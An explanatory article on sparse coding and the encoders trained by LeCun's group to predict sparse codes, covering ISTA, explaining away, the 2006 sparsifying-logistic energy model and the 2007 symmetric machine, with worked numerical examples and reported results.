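# Predictive sparse decomposition and encoders trained to predict sparse codes

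## Sparse coding and the cost of finding a code

Sparse coding represents an input, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few vectors taken from a larger set. The set is called a dictionary, its vectors are called atoms, and the list of weights for an input, most of them zero, is called its sparse code. The method grew out of work on the visual cortex in the 1990s, and by the late 2000s computer-vision researchers were using it to extract features for object recognition. Its main drawback was that it was slow, because no simple formula gives the code and a program has to search for it step by step for every new input.

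Between 2006 and 2010, Yann LeCun's group at New York University tried to avoid the search by training encoders to predict its result. An encoder is a function that maps an input to a code in a fixed number of steps. The group's best-known method is predictive sparse decomposition (PSD), which learns a dictionary and an encoder together. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun described it in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2008). Sparse autoencoders also replace the search with an encoder. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) call them the standard tool for finding interpretable concepts in the activations of large neural networks.

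### Patches and dictionaries

A grey-scale patch of 9×9 pixels can be written as a vector of 81 brightness values. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that any one image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set. They contrasted this approach with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance and suits data shaped like a Gaussian cloud. Lines and edges, especially curved ones, involve more than the pairwise correlations between pixels that PCA captures, and its components for natural images spread over the whole patch.

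A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, count the input's effective dimensions. Image patches have far fewer of these than pixels, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Kavukcuoglu and his co-authors found that 47 principal components capture 95% of the variance in 9×9 patches, so they could call a dictionary of 64 atoms overcomplete even though a patch has 81 pixels.

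An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the input has entries, so the atoms cannot all be at right angles to each other. Infinitely many sets of weights usually reconstruct the same patch, so we need a rule for choosing one.

### The objective

Write x for the input, D for the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and z for the code. The rule is to choose the z that minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

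The product Dz is the reconstruction, so the first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Exact inference means iterating to convergence to find the code that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

Counting the nonzero weights would measure sparsity more directly, but minimizing the count requires a combinatorial search over subsets of atoms, which is intractable in high dimensions, as Kavukcuoglu and colleagues note. Using the sum of absolute values instead makes the problem convex, and for exact reconstruction it gives the same code as the count if that code is sparse enough. It also favours a few large weights over many small ones. A penalty on squares would be the same for the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), since the squares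 sum to 1 for both, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.4. The exact form of the penalty seems not to be critical for learning from images, since Olshausen and Field tried three, including the absolute value, and got qualitatively similar results.

If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise and each weight has a Laplace prior (a distribution with a sharp peak at zero), the minimizing code is also the most probable one given the input.

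The sparsity penalty works only if the lengths of the atoms are constrained. Multiplying an atom by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty on that weight to a tenth. Without a constraint, the atoms would grow and the weights would shrink until the sparsity term had no effect. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues rescaled every atom to length one after each update. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths so that every weight kept the same variance, and Lee, Battle and colleagues put an upper bound on the lengths in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006).

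### Learning the dictionary

The dictionary is learned by minimizing the same objective over a collection of inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that the objective is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but not in both at once. The usual procedure therefore alternates between them. It finds the code of an input with D fixed, then holds the code fixed and moves D a small step in the direction (x − Dz)zᵀ. This step shifts each active atom towards the part of the input that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to that atom's weight. The procedure then restores the atoms' lengths and takes the next input.

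Olshausen and Field ran this scheme with 192 atoms on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They started from random atoms, solved for each patch's code until the objective changed by less than 1%, and updated the dictionary after every 100 patches. The atoms settled after about 4,000 updates. Most had become small oriented edge and bar detectors at various scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

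Four thousand updates at 100 patches each require about 400,000 separate searches. Even after the dictionary is final, each new patch needs its own search. The 2008 object recognition system of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed features at 128×128 positions, or 16,384 codes per image.

### ISTA, step by step

The standard method of exact inference is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It starts from z = 0 and repeats one update:

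z ← h(z + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz))

Each pass multiplies the current code by D to get the reconstruction, then subtracts that from the input to get the residual. It multiplies the residual by Dᵀ, which gives the residual's inner product with each atom and so measures how much of the missing part that atom could supply. It then adds 1/L times these inner products to the weights in the code. Finally, it applies the shrinkage function h, which moves each weight towards zero by λ/L, or sets it to zero if it was already closer than that. The loop stops when the code barely changes from one pass to the next.

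The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, or the steps may overshoot. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the algorithm in the same form, with a step size just under the reciprocal of that eigenvalue. Some papers leave the ½ out of the objective, which introduces a factor of 2 in the step.

*An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) shows most clearly why this simple recipe reaches the minimum. The objective is hard to minimize directly because the term ‖Dz‖² ties the weights together wherever atoms overlap. Daubechies and her colleagues add a second function that cancels ‖Dz‖² and is zero at the current code and positive everywhere else. The sum splits into a separate problem for each weight, which the shrinkage function solves.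 Because the sum lies above the true objective and touches it at the current code, minimizing the sum can never raise the objective. They proved that repeating this step leads to a minimizer.

Almost all the computation in a pass is in the two matrix products. With n entries in the input and m atoms, each product takes about mn multiplications. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, used a dictionary of 400 atoms for 10×10 patches, so each product takes 40,000 multiplications and each pass takes 80,000. They also write the update as h(Wx + Sz), where W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L. A program can compute both matrices in advance. The matrix S, which they call the mutual inhibition matrix, holds the overlaps between atoms. Multiplying by it takes m² operations, or mk if only k weights are nonzero.

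Each iteration takes little computation, but finding a code takes many of them. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that after k iterations of ISTA the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by k. By that bound, ten times the accuracy takes ten times the iterations. Their accelerated version, FISTA, applies the update to a point extrapolated from the last two codes, which improves the bound to a constant over k² with almost no extra computation. On one image-deblurring problem, ISTA had a higher objective after 1,000 iterations than FISTA had after 100. Even so, according to Gregor and LeCun, FISTA may need several dozen iterations for an accurate code. Forty iterations of 80,000 multiplications each come to 3.2 million for one 10×10 patch, eighty times as many as multiplying the patch by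 a matrix once.

Two other exact methods are faster. Feature-sign search, by Lee and colleagues, guesses which weights are positive, negative or zero. With the signs fixed, the absolute values become linear terms, and the weights can be found by solving a system of linear equations. If the result contradicts the guess, the algorithm revises the guess and solves again. Every revision lowers the objective and there are finitely many sign patterns, so it reaches the exact minimum in a finite number of steps. In MATLAB on a 2 GHz processor of the time, it took 2.16 seconds on 100 natural image patches with 512 atoms, compared with 3.62 for the next fastest method and 388 for a general-purpose solver. At that rate, an image with 16,384 positions would still take about six minutes.

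Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, always the one whose best value differs most from its current value. Each change takes only on the order of m operations. Gregor and LeCun found that it consistently gave better codes than FISTA with considerably less computation, and they used it to produce the exact codes in their experiments.

### Two atoms and one input

A small example shows what the repetition is for. It uses the unit-length atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the input (1, 0), and λ = 0.1.

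The input coincides with the first atom, so the code should need only that atom. Coordinate descent finds this code in one update. The inner products of the input with the atoms are 1 and 0.8, and the largest available change is to raise the first weight from 0 to 0.9, which is the first inner product minus λ. That leaves a residual of (0.1, 0), whose inner product with the second atom is 0.08. This is below λ, which is 0.1, so the second weight stays at zero and the search ends. The exact code is (0.9, 0), and the objective is 0.095, with 0.005 from the error and 0.09 from the weights.

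Now suppose that an encoder has only one pass, in which it multiplies the input by the transposed dictionary and shrinks the results by λ. The inner products 1 and 0.8 become the code (0.9, 0.7). Both atoms are active, the reconstruction is (1.46, 0.42), and the objective is 0.354. The second atom is active because it is similar to the input, and the encoder does not correct for the part they share that the first atom has already accounted for.

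Explaining away is the suppression of one atom because another already accounts for the same part of the input. The term comes from reasoning about causes. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of feature learning, illustrates it with a householder who hears that the burglar alarm has gone off and fears a break-in, then relaxes on learning that there was a small earthquake nearby. Burglary and earthquake are independent, but once the alarm has sounded, evidence for one counts against the other. In sparse coding, the atoms correspond to the possible causes and the patch to the alarm. According to the review, explaining away lets exact inference pick the most fitting atoms from a very overcomplete dictionary and set the rest to zero, even if they correlate strongly with the input. Gregor and LeCun give a visual example with two edge detectors at nearly the same orientation. In a one-pass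 encoder, an edge that matches the first will switch on both.

ISTA does explain away, but gradually. With L = 2, its first pass on the example gives (0.45, 0.35). The first weight then rises while the second falls, until the second reaches exactly zero at iteration 21. These steps are small because the two atoms overlap heavily, so shifting weight from one to the other changes the reconstruction very little.

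An encoder does not have to use the transposed dictionary, and in this example it can do better. With two atoms in two dimensions, D has an inverse, and an encoder that multiplies by the inverse before shrinking returns exactly (0.9, 0) for this input. This works because the encoder's filter for the second atom is now at right angles to the first atom. It fails with a third atom in the plane, because a filter at right angles to two atoms that point in different directions would have to be zero. Thresholds can hide some of the resulting leakage, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that one-pass encoders still fall short. Gregor and LeCun's remedy was to train encoders with built-in inhibition between atoms.

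### Amortized inference and the quality of a code

Exact inference runs a new search for each input's code. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes sparse coding as having a decoder whose parameters are the dictionary and an encoder that has no parameters because it is the search itself. Amortized inference instead trains one encoder for all inputs, so after training, finding each code takes a small, fixed amount of computation.

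*Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) runs FISTA to find codes for the training inputs and fits the encoder to those codes by squared error. A sparse autoencoder instead trains its encoder and decoder directly to reconstruct the input through a sparse code, without running a search. With either method, the encoder may return a worse code than a search would find with the same dictionary and objective. This shortfall is called the amortization gap.

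The size of the gap depends on the measure. The obvious one is the distance from the exact code, which Gregor and LeCun report as a squared error. Another is the value of the objective, which Lee and colleagues use to compare solvers by how far each ends above the lowest value that any of them reached. A third is how sparse the code is and whether the right atoms are active. The four codes below, all for the input (1, 0) in the example, rank differently depending on the column.

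| Code | Squared distance from exact code | Objective | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: (0.9, 0) | 0 | 0.095 | first |
| ISTA stopped after 10 iterations: (0.77, 0.12) | 0.03 | 0.101 | both |
| One pass: (0.9, 0.7) | 0.49 | 0.354 | both |
| Best code with the second atom alone: (0, 0.7) | 1.30 | 0.255 | second |

The one-pass code is closer to the exact code than the code in the last row is, but its objective is worse. The code in the last row is as sparse as the exact code but uses the wrong atom. After ten iterations, ISTA's objective is within about 6% of the minimum, but its code still uses an atom that should be off. The same thing happens at full scale. In tests by Lee and colleagues on natural images, the general-purpose solver came within a few billionths of the best objective, but its codes tended to contain many very small nonzero weights.

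The fourth measure is usefulness for a later task, such as recognizing the object in a picture, which can't be determined from the columns. Experiments by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng give some reason to expect exact codes to do well here. *Representation Learning* reports that their sparse codes clearly beat other strong encodings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples per class. The advantage seems to come from the encoding, since *Deep Learning of Representations* interprets the same experiments as suggesting that sparse coding is no better than other methods at learning the dictionary. But exact codes can be unstable, meaning that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best code. LeCun's 2010 slides, *Learning Hierarchies of Visual Features*, list both this instability and slowness as problems of sparse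 coding. Two nearly parallel atoms are enough to cause the instability, because a slight rotation of the input moves the weight from one to the other. A classifier might do better with a less accurate code that varies smoothly.

LeCun's group describes sparse coding in terms of energy, a number that measures how badly an input and a code fit together. Here the energy is the sparse coding objective. Inference searches for the code with the lowest energy, and that lowest value is the energy of the input. Training adjusts the dictionary to lower the energy of the training inputs. The energy of inputs unlike them has to stay higher, because otherwise a low energy would not indicate that an input resembles the data. In the two-atom example, the input (1, 0) has energy 0.095. The input (0, 1) has the same length but lies near neither atom. Its best code is about (−0.83, 1.17), two large weights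 that partly cancel, and its energy is 0.25.

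## The 2006 energy-based model with a sparsifying logistic

LeCun's group first built a trained encoder into the energy in 2006. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues gave the energy two parts: the error in reconstructing the input from a code, and the distance between that code and the encoder's prediction of it. During training, a short search finds a code that keeps both parts low. After training, the encoder computes the code directly, without the search.

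Their slides for a 2006 summer school, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, present the model as a combination of two older designs. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding has only a decoder, while the product of experts, a probabilistic model, has only an encoder. The product of experts computes codes quickly, but training it requires computationally intensive random sampling, and it has no direct way to reconstruct a patch from its code.

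### The two energies

As before, x is the input and D is the dictionary. The encoder is a matrix W, whose rows are its filters, and its prediction is the product Wx. The code z is a separate vector that the training program may set to any value. A nonlinear function then turns z into a sparse code z̄ with entries between 0 and 1, and the decoder multiplies z̄ by D. The energy is

E(x, z) = ½‖z − Wx‖² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖²

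The first term is the code prediction energy and the second is the reconstruction energy. They have equal weight here, though PSD later made the weight on the prediction term adjustable.

Ranzato and colleagues did not penalize the size of the code, because such a penalty would require repeatedly rescaling the atoms. Since large entries of z̄ are not penalized, longer atoms bring no advantage. They did add small penalties on the entries of W and D, which suppress noise and encourage each filter to cover a small area.

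### The sparsifying logistic

All of the sparsity comes from the function between z and z̄, which they named the sparsifying logistic. Let i number the entries of the code, or units, and let k number the training samples in the order in which the program visits them. Then

z̄ᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) / ζᵢ(k)

ζᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) + (1 − η) ζᵢ(k − 1)

The quantity ζᵢ is a running average of exp(βzᵢ) over the samples. The newest sample enters with weight η, and the weights of older samples are multiplied by 1 − η at each step. The output z̄ᵢ is the newest sample's share of that average, so a unit gives a large output only when its value is high compared with its recent values.

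Dividing through by the numerator shows that this is an ordinary logistic function with a moving threshold:

z̄ᵢ(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(zᵢ(k) − tᵢ))), where tᵢ = (1/β) log((1 − η) ζᵢ(k − 1) / η)

With β = 1 and η = 0.02, the settings for natural images, a unit whose value has been 0 for a long time has a running average of 1, a threshold of log 49 (about 3.9) and an output of 0.02. If its next value is 6, the output jumps to 0.89. That value also raises the running average to about 9 and the threshold to 6.1, so a second 6 in a row gives only 0.48 and a third gives 0.33. If the value stayed at 6, the output would eventually fall back to 0.02.

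The parameter η controls how rarely a unit is active by limiting its average output. To see this, the formula can be rearranged as ζᵢ(k − 1)/ζᵢ(k) = (1 − z̄ᵢ(k))/(1 − η). As long as the running average neither grows nor shrinks indefinitely, the geometric mean of these ratios over many samples is about 1, so the geometric mean of 1 − z̄ᵢ is about 1 − η. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so the average of z̄ᵢ is at most about η. The parameter β sets the steepness of the logistic, and the outputs change from graded to almost binary as it increases.

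The ceiling limits one unit's activity across many samples, not the number of units active for one sample. With 200 units and η = 0.02, the outputs for a patch add up to at most 4 on average, but the formula allows a particular patch to activate 50 units. Ranzato and colleagues call sparsity across samples "temporal", as opposed to "spatial" sparsity within a code. Ordinary sparse coding penalizes every nonzero weight on every input, but it would allow the same few atoms to be used for every input while the rest went unused, and preventing that takes extra normalization. The sparsifying logistic prevents it automatically. However, two codes that reconstruct a patch equally well have the same reconstruction energy regardless of how many atoms each uses, so the method doesn't favor the one with fewer.

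Some units, however, have to be active all the time to represent the average brightness of a patch, so the program capped the running averages at 10⁹, which lets a unit with a large enough value stay on. Subtracting each patch's own mean removed the need for the cap. After training, the program froze the running averages, and each unit became a plain logistic with a fixed threshold.

### Three training steps

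For each training sample, the program does the following.

1. It computes the encoder's prediction Wx and sets z to it.
2. It holds W and D fixed and lowers the energy by gradient descent on z.
3. It holds z fixed and takes one gradient step on W and D.

The second step adjusts each zᵢ by gradient descent. The prediction term moves zᵢ towards the encoder's value. The reconstruction term changes it in proportion to the inner product of atom i with the residual x − Dz̄, multiplied by the slope of the logistic, βz̄ᵢ(1 − z̄ᵢ). For natural images, the step size started at 0.1 and fell by a fifth every 10 iterations, with a limit of 100 iterations. After the first few thousand samples, the descent needed 4 iterations on average.

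In the third step, D moves in the direction (x − Dz̄)z̄ᵀ, as in ordinary sparse coding, and W moves in the direction (z − Wx)xᵀ. The update to W is a linear regression step with the codes from the search as targets. These targets depend on the encoder, because the prediction term keeps them near Wx during the search. The dictionary therefore learns from codes that the encoder can almost produce, and the two matrices adapt to each other. If the encoder were fitted after the dictionary was finished, the dictionary could not adapt to it.

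The logistic makes the energy non-convex in z, unlike the sparse coding objective, so the descent may stop at a local minimum. The summer-school slides by Ranzato and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations that it is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution.

### Why the code is free

A simpler design would set z equal to Wx instead of treating it as a separate variable, and train both matrices by backpropagating the reconstruction error through the decoder, the logistic and the encoder. This is an ordinary autoencoder, and the model becomes one if the prediction term gets a very large weight. Ranzato and colleagues report that this kind of training fails. If the code is sparse, the logistic is almost always on its flat part. With β = 1, its slope is 0.0196 at an output of 0.02, compared with 0.25 at its steepest point. Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues write in *A Unified Energy-Based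 Framework for Unsupervised Learning*, a 2007 paper that restates the model, that the gradient "all but vanishes" on its way to the encoder.

This explanation is incomplete, because the search over z also goes through the flat logistic. The 2006 paper suggests that the search may succeed anyway because it has far more variables to adjust. In the natural-image experiment there were 100,000 codes of 200 entries, or 20 million numbers, but the encoder had only 28,800 weights. The extra degrees of freedom would make the problem better conditioned and the descent less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum.

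The equations suggest a more specific reason. At a minimum of the energy the two forces on each zᵢ balance, so zᵢ − (Wx)ᵢ, the error that trains the encoder, equals the inner product of the atom with the residual times the slope of the logistic. An autoencoder's gradient contains the same product, but the autoencoder evaluates it at the encoder's output, while the free-code method evaluates it at the code the search reaches. Suppose there is one atom of length 6, the input equals that atom, the threshold is 3.9 and the encoder's output is 0. The autoencoder's training signal for this unit is 0.69. In the free-code method, descent raises the code from 0 to about 4.07, where the logistic is steep, and the training signal is then 4.07, about six times as large. If the residual is too small to move a unit off the flat part of the logistic, the encoder learns little about that unit under either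 method.

PSD later dropped the sparsifying logistic, so the argument from saturation no longer applied, but it kept the free code. In his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning of Feature Hierarchies*, Ranzato (2009) compared PSD with and without the search during training and concluded that the search was crucial for highly overcomplete codes and otherwise unnecessary.

### Filters and the accuracy of the encoder

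The first experiment used 100,000 grey-scale patches of 12×12 pixels from photographs in the Berkeley segmentation dataset. The code had 200 units, about twice the effective dimension of the patches. The only preprocessing was to subtract one global mean and divide by a constant, whereas many earlier methods had to decorrelate the pixels or filter the images first. Training took less than 30 minutes on a 2 GHz processor, and the filters looked much like the final ones after a few minutes. They were small oriented edge detectors at various scales, like those Olshausen and Field had obtained with a full search for every patch.

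The encoder and decoder filters were nearly identical up to a scale factor. (*Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, a 2007 paper by Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, made them exactly the same by using one matrix for both.) The trained encoder is therefore close to a transposed dictionary followed by a threshold for each unit, and like the one-pass encoder in the two-atom example, it cannot explain away. During training, the search can do so to some extent, because two active atoms that cover the same part of the input overshoot in the reconstruction, and the residual then reduces both activations. The search is not used after training, so this correction is lost.

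It is unknown how much accuracy was lost this way. Ranzato and colleagues write that a pass through the trained encoder gives "an accurate prediction" of the minimum-energy code, but they report neither the distance between the two nor a comparison with exact sparse codes. The average of 4 iterations is indirect evidence that the prediction was close to where the search ended. This evidence is weak because the prediction term pulls the minimum towards the encoder's output, and inactive units tend to move little where the logistic is flat. Even a perfect prediction of this minimum could be far from the code with the best reconstruction. The group first published a comparison with exact codes in 2008, when Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested PSD.

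The 2007 paper by Ranzato and colleagues includes a more practical test, removing noise from photographs. They trained the model on 8×8 patches with 256 units, giving the encoder a noisy patch and the decoder the clean one as its target. To clean an image, they ran every overlapping patch through the encoder and decoder once, without a search, and averaged the results. They compared this with three specialized methods on five standard images at three noise levels. One of these methods, by Michael Elad and Michal Aharon, also uses a learned dictionary but searches for a sparse code for each patch. The encoder scored better than that method in 11 of the 15 comparisons, although it was 2 decibels worse on the Barbara image at the lowest noise level. Against the strongest competitor, a wavelet method by Javier Portilla and colleagues, it scored better in only 3 of 15. Single-pass codes were evidently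 good enough for this task, but the scores don't isolate the effect of skipping the search because the systems also differed in their dictionaries and training.

### Handwritten digits

The other experiments used MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Trained on whole digits with 196 units and η = 0.01, the model learned filters that resemble straight and curly pen strokes. The model reconstructs a digit by adding a few of these filters. In Ranzato and colleagues' example, every stroke has a weight of 1 or 0.8, so the code is nearly binary.

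For classification, they used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image. It had the layout of LeCun's earlier LeNet-5 but many more filters, with 50 in the first layer. They trained the sparse model on 5×5 patches of digits and copied its 50 encoder filters into that layer. They then trained the network on labelled digits in the usual way, except that the first layer stayed fixed for the first 10 passes through the data. They compared the result with the same network started from random weights.

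| Training set | Random first layer | First layer from the sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 digits | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 digits | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 digits plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

The distorted copies are the training digits after random elastic warping, a technique from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt's *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They had used it to set the previous record, an error rate of 0.40%. The new rate of 0.39%, one fewer error on the 10,000 test images, was the lowest reported on MNIST, but Ranzato and colleagues say that it does not differ statistically from 0.40%.

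The gains over random weights are also small, at 10 to 12 fewer mistakes in each row. If the two networks' errors were independent, chance would typically move the difference between 70 and 60 mistakes by about 11. Both networks were tested on the same images, so a paired comparison might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't give one. The best evidence for a real effect is that the sparse filters helped at all three training-set sizes. In the slides by Ranzato and colleagues, the two networks trained without distorted copies had training errors of 0.01% and 0.00%, so any benefit was in how well they handled new digits.

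These results concern the filters, not the codes, because the classifier used the encoder's weights only as a starting point and later training could change them. An encoder that predicted its codes poorly could still have supplied good stroke detectors.

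## The 2007 symmetric machine and the information in a code

In 2007 LeCun's group published a general argument for sparse codes and a second model, the sparse encoding symmetric machine (SESM). The argument starts from the fact that training can fail by producing a model that reconstructs every possible input perfectly. Such a model's energy is equally low everywhere, so it can't distinguish a handwritten digit from random pixels.

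Ranzato and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, using the reconstruction error as the energy. PCA with two components copies every point of the plane exactly, so its energy is zero everywhere. An autoencoder with 20 hidden units, trained only to reduce the average error on the spiral, also had almost flat energy across the plane. K-means clustering, which replaces each point with the nearest of 20 prototypes, gave low energy along the spiral and high energy elsewhere, but the low region was bumpy. The group's 2006 sparse model with 20 units produced a smooth region of low energy along the spiral. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from a two-dimensional example, since the real difficulties arise in high dimensions.

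### A substitute for the partition function

Probabilistic models prevent flat energies by normalization. Write F(x) for the energy of an input, which is the lowest energy that any code gives it. The model assigns x a probability proportional to exp(−βF(x)), where β is a positive constant, and the probabilities of all inputs must sum to one. Maximizing the probability of the training data then means minimizing

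average of F over the training inputs + (1/β) log ∫ exp(−βF(y)) dy

The second term, the log partition function, contains an integral over every possible input y. Reducing it raises the energy of all inputs, most strongly where the model assigns high probability. A flat surface is no longer a good solution, because lowering the energy everywhere by the same amount leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged.

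The integral takes the most computation. For the spiral, Ranzato and colleagues replaced it with a sum over a grid of 101×101 points. A grid with 101 values per pixel for an 8×8 patch would have about 10¹²⁸ points. Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut, takes a few random steps away from each training input and raises the energy only at the points it reaches. Normalization also has a drawback for models that are supposed to reconstruct their inputs, because only differences in energy matter and training can leave the reconstruction error of the training inputs large.

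The group's alternative was to limit how much information the code can carry. A k-means code with 20 possible values carries at most log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3, and at most 20 inputs can have zero error. Moving the prototypes towards the data leaves the energy high elsewhere without an explicit step to raise it.

A sparse code imposes a looser limit. With no active atoms, a model can reconstruct only inputs near the origin. With one active atom, it can also reconstruct inputs near the lines through the atoms. If the inputs are two-dimensional, two active atoms in different directions can reconstruct any of them. Ranzato proved more generally in his thesis that allowing fewer nonzero weights shrinks the volume of inputs whose error is below a small threshold. The proof assumes a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, whereas SESM and ordinary sparse coding only penalize activity.

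In the introduction to the SESM paper, Ranzato and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not directly maximize likelihood and call it "a crude approximation". They first replace an integral over all codes with the single best code, which is reasonable if one code is much more probable than the rest. They then drop the log partition function and penalize the information in the code instead. This penalty limits how much of the input space can have low energy, but it does not control which parts do. For example, an atom fitted to one group of inputs also reconstructs other points along its line, including points that never occur in the data.

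Conversely, according to the textbook chapter *Autoencoders*, variational autoencoders, which are trained to approximately maximize the probability of the data, can have overcomplete codes without an added penalty on the codes.

### The symmetric machine

SESM uses one matrix for both directions. The decoder multiplies by the dictionary D and the encoder multiplies by its transpose, so each atom is also the filter that detects it. With b and c for the biases of the encoder and decoder, the training loss for an input x and code z is

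αₑ‖z − (Dᵀx + b)‖² + ‖x − (D l(z) + c)‖² + αₛ Σᵢ log(1 + l(zᵢ)²) + αᵣ‖D‖₁

The first two terms are the prediction and reconstruction errors, as in the 2006 model. The third penalizes active units, and the fourth, the sum of the absolute values of D's entries, serves the same purpose as the 2006 model's penalties on its matrices. The constants αₑ, αₛ and αᵣ weight the terms, and αₑ is 1 in all the experiments.

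The function l is a logistic, l(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−gz)), with the gain g fixed at 7. It replaces the moving thresholds of the 2006 model. At this gain, an input of −0.5 gives an output of 0.03 and an input of 0.5 gives 0.97, so most outputs are close to 0 or 1.

The logarithmic penalty corresponds to a Student-t prior, which has a peak at zero and heavy tails, on the outputs of the logistic. Olshausen and Field had tried this penalty, but the logistic changes its effect. For weights larger than 1 the curve flattens, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. SESM's outputs never exceed 1, and the curve gets steeper as they rise from 0 to 1, so the penalty is smaller for two units at 0.5 (0.45 in total) than for one unit at 1 (0.69). The penalty reduces total activity, but the nearly binary codes must come mainly from the steep logistic. The penalty applies to each active unit on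 each input, unlike the 2006 nonlinearity.

Training alternates between updating the code and updating the parameters, as in the 2006 model. After training on 20,000 MNIST digits with αₛ at 0.2, the atoms resembled pen strokes. After training on 30,000 natural image patches of 8×8 pixels, the 128 atoms were a mixture of local edge detectors, more global patterns and a few that encode average brightness.

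### Why atoms grow and how sharing stops them

In sparse coding, unless the atoms' lengths are constrained, the atoms grow while the codes shrink, and adding a separate encoder does not prevent this. If the codes and the encoder's filters both shrink by a factor of ten, so do the predictions, and the squared prediction error falls to a hundredth of its previous value. With a linear decoder, none of the reconstruction, sparsity or prediction terms stops the atoms from growing.

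With shared weights, the encoder's filters have to grow along with the atoms. In a linear model with an atom of length s and an input of length 1 in the same direction, correct reconstruction needs a coefficient of 1/s, but the encoder outputs s. The two agree only when s is 1. If s were 10, the reconstruction would be 100 times too large.

SESM's logistic and biases complicate the calculation, but long atoms still make a unit's contribution very sensitive to small changes in the input. An atom of length 100 could contribute a vector of length 1 if its unit output 0.01, which requires a value of about −0.66 before the logistic. A change of only 0.02 in the input along the atom would then raise the encoder's value by 2, switching the unit almost fully on and increasing the length of its contribution from 1 to nearly 100.

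The usual remedy is to rescale the atoms after every update. Ranzato and colleagues object that rescaling makes it unclear which objective the procedure minimizes, whereas SESM needs only gradient descent on one loss. But they don't report a version with the same loss and separate weights, and the penalty on D also discourages long atoms, so their experiments don't show how much of the stability comes from sharing weights.

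Sharing a matrix becomes awkward when the decoder has several layers. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* constrains the codes instead, adding a penalty when the standard deviation of a code entry over a batch of inputs falls below a threshold. This prevents the codes from all shrinking, so the decoder's weights can remain unconstrained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) still rescales the decoder columns to length one, and it ties the encoder to the decoder only at the start of training.

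### Reconstruction, entropy and digit recognition

Ranzato and colleagues compared SESM with PCA and a restricted Boltzmann machine, each with 200 units and trained on the first 20,000 MNIST digits. Like SESM, a restricted Boltzmann machine has one shared matrix and logistic units, but its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities given by the logistic, and it is trained with contrastive divergence. Because the two architectures are almost the same, the comparison is close to a test of limiting the information in the code against approximating the partition function. However, Ranzato and colleagues note that random binary units also limit the information in a code, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two approaches.

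The first experiment measured reconstruction error against entropy, the number of bits needed to store the code. The program rounded each unit's output to either 5 or 256 levels and reconstructed test digits from the rounded codes. It then pooled the values of all units to estimate the bits per unit. With 200 units and 784 pixels, 256 levels allow at most about 2 bits per pixel.

PCA had the lowest error with 256 levels but the highest with 5. Coarse rounding affected the Boltzmann machine very little, which the paper attributes to its training with random samples. SESM seemed to give the best trade-off between error and entropy. But the entropy estimate probably puts PCA at a disadvantage, because it assumes that all units have the same distribution. The leading principal components vary far more than the last ones, so storing each component with its own code would take fewer bits.

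In the second experiment, the codes were the input to a linear classifier trained with 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled digits per class, using ten random choices of training set. The paper presents the error rates only as plots and draws these conclusions:

- Learned features gave better recognition than raw pixels, except for PCA with few labels.
- The Boltzmann machine was competitive when labels were few.
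- SESM had the best performance overall with larger training sets, at a sparsity setting that accepted some reconstruction error in return for lower entropy.
- The method with the lowest reconstruction error did not have the lowest recognition error.
- At equal recognition error, the Boltzmann machine's codes used more bits than SESM's.

These results fit the argument that good reconstruction alone is not enough. But SESM was tested at five values of αₛ, from 0.05 to 1, which gave it five chances to do best, and Ranzato and colleagues mention no similar range of settings for its competitors. They note that the best classifier used the codes with the best trade-off, call this a "coincidence", in quotation marks, and leave the explanation to future work.

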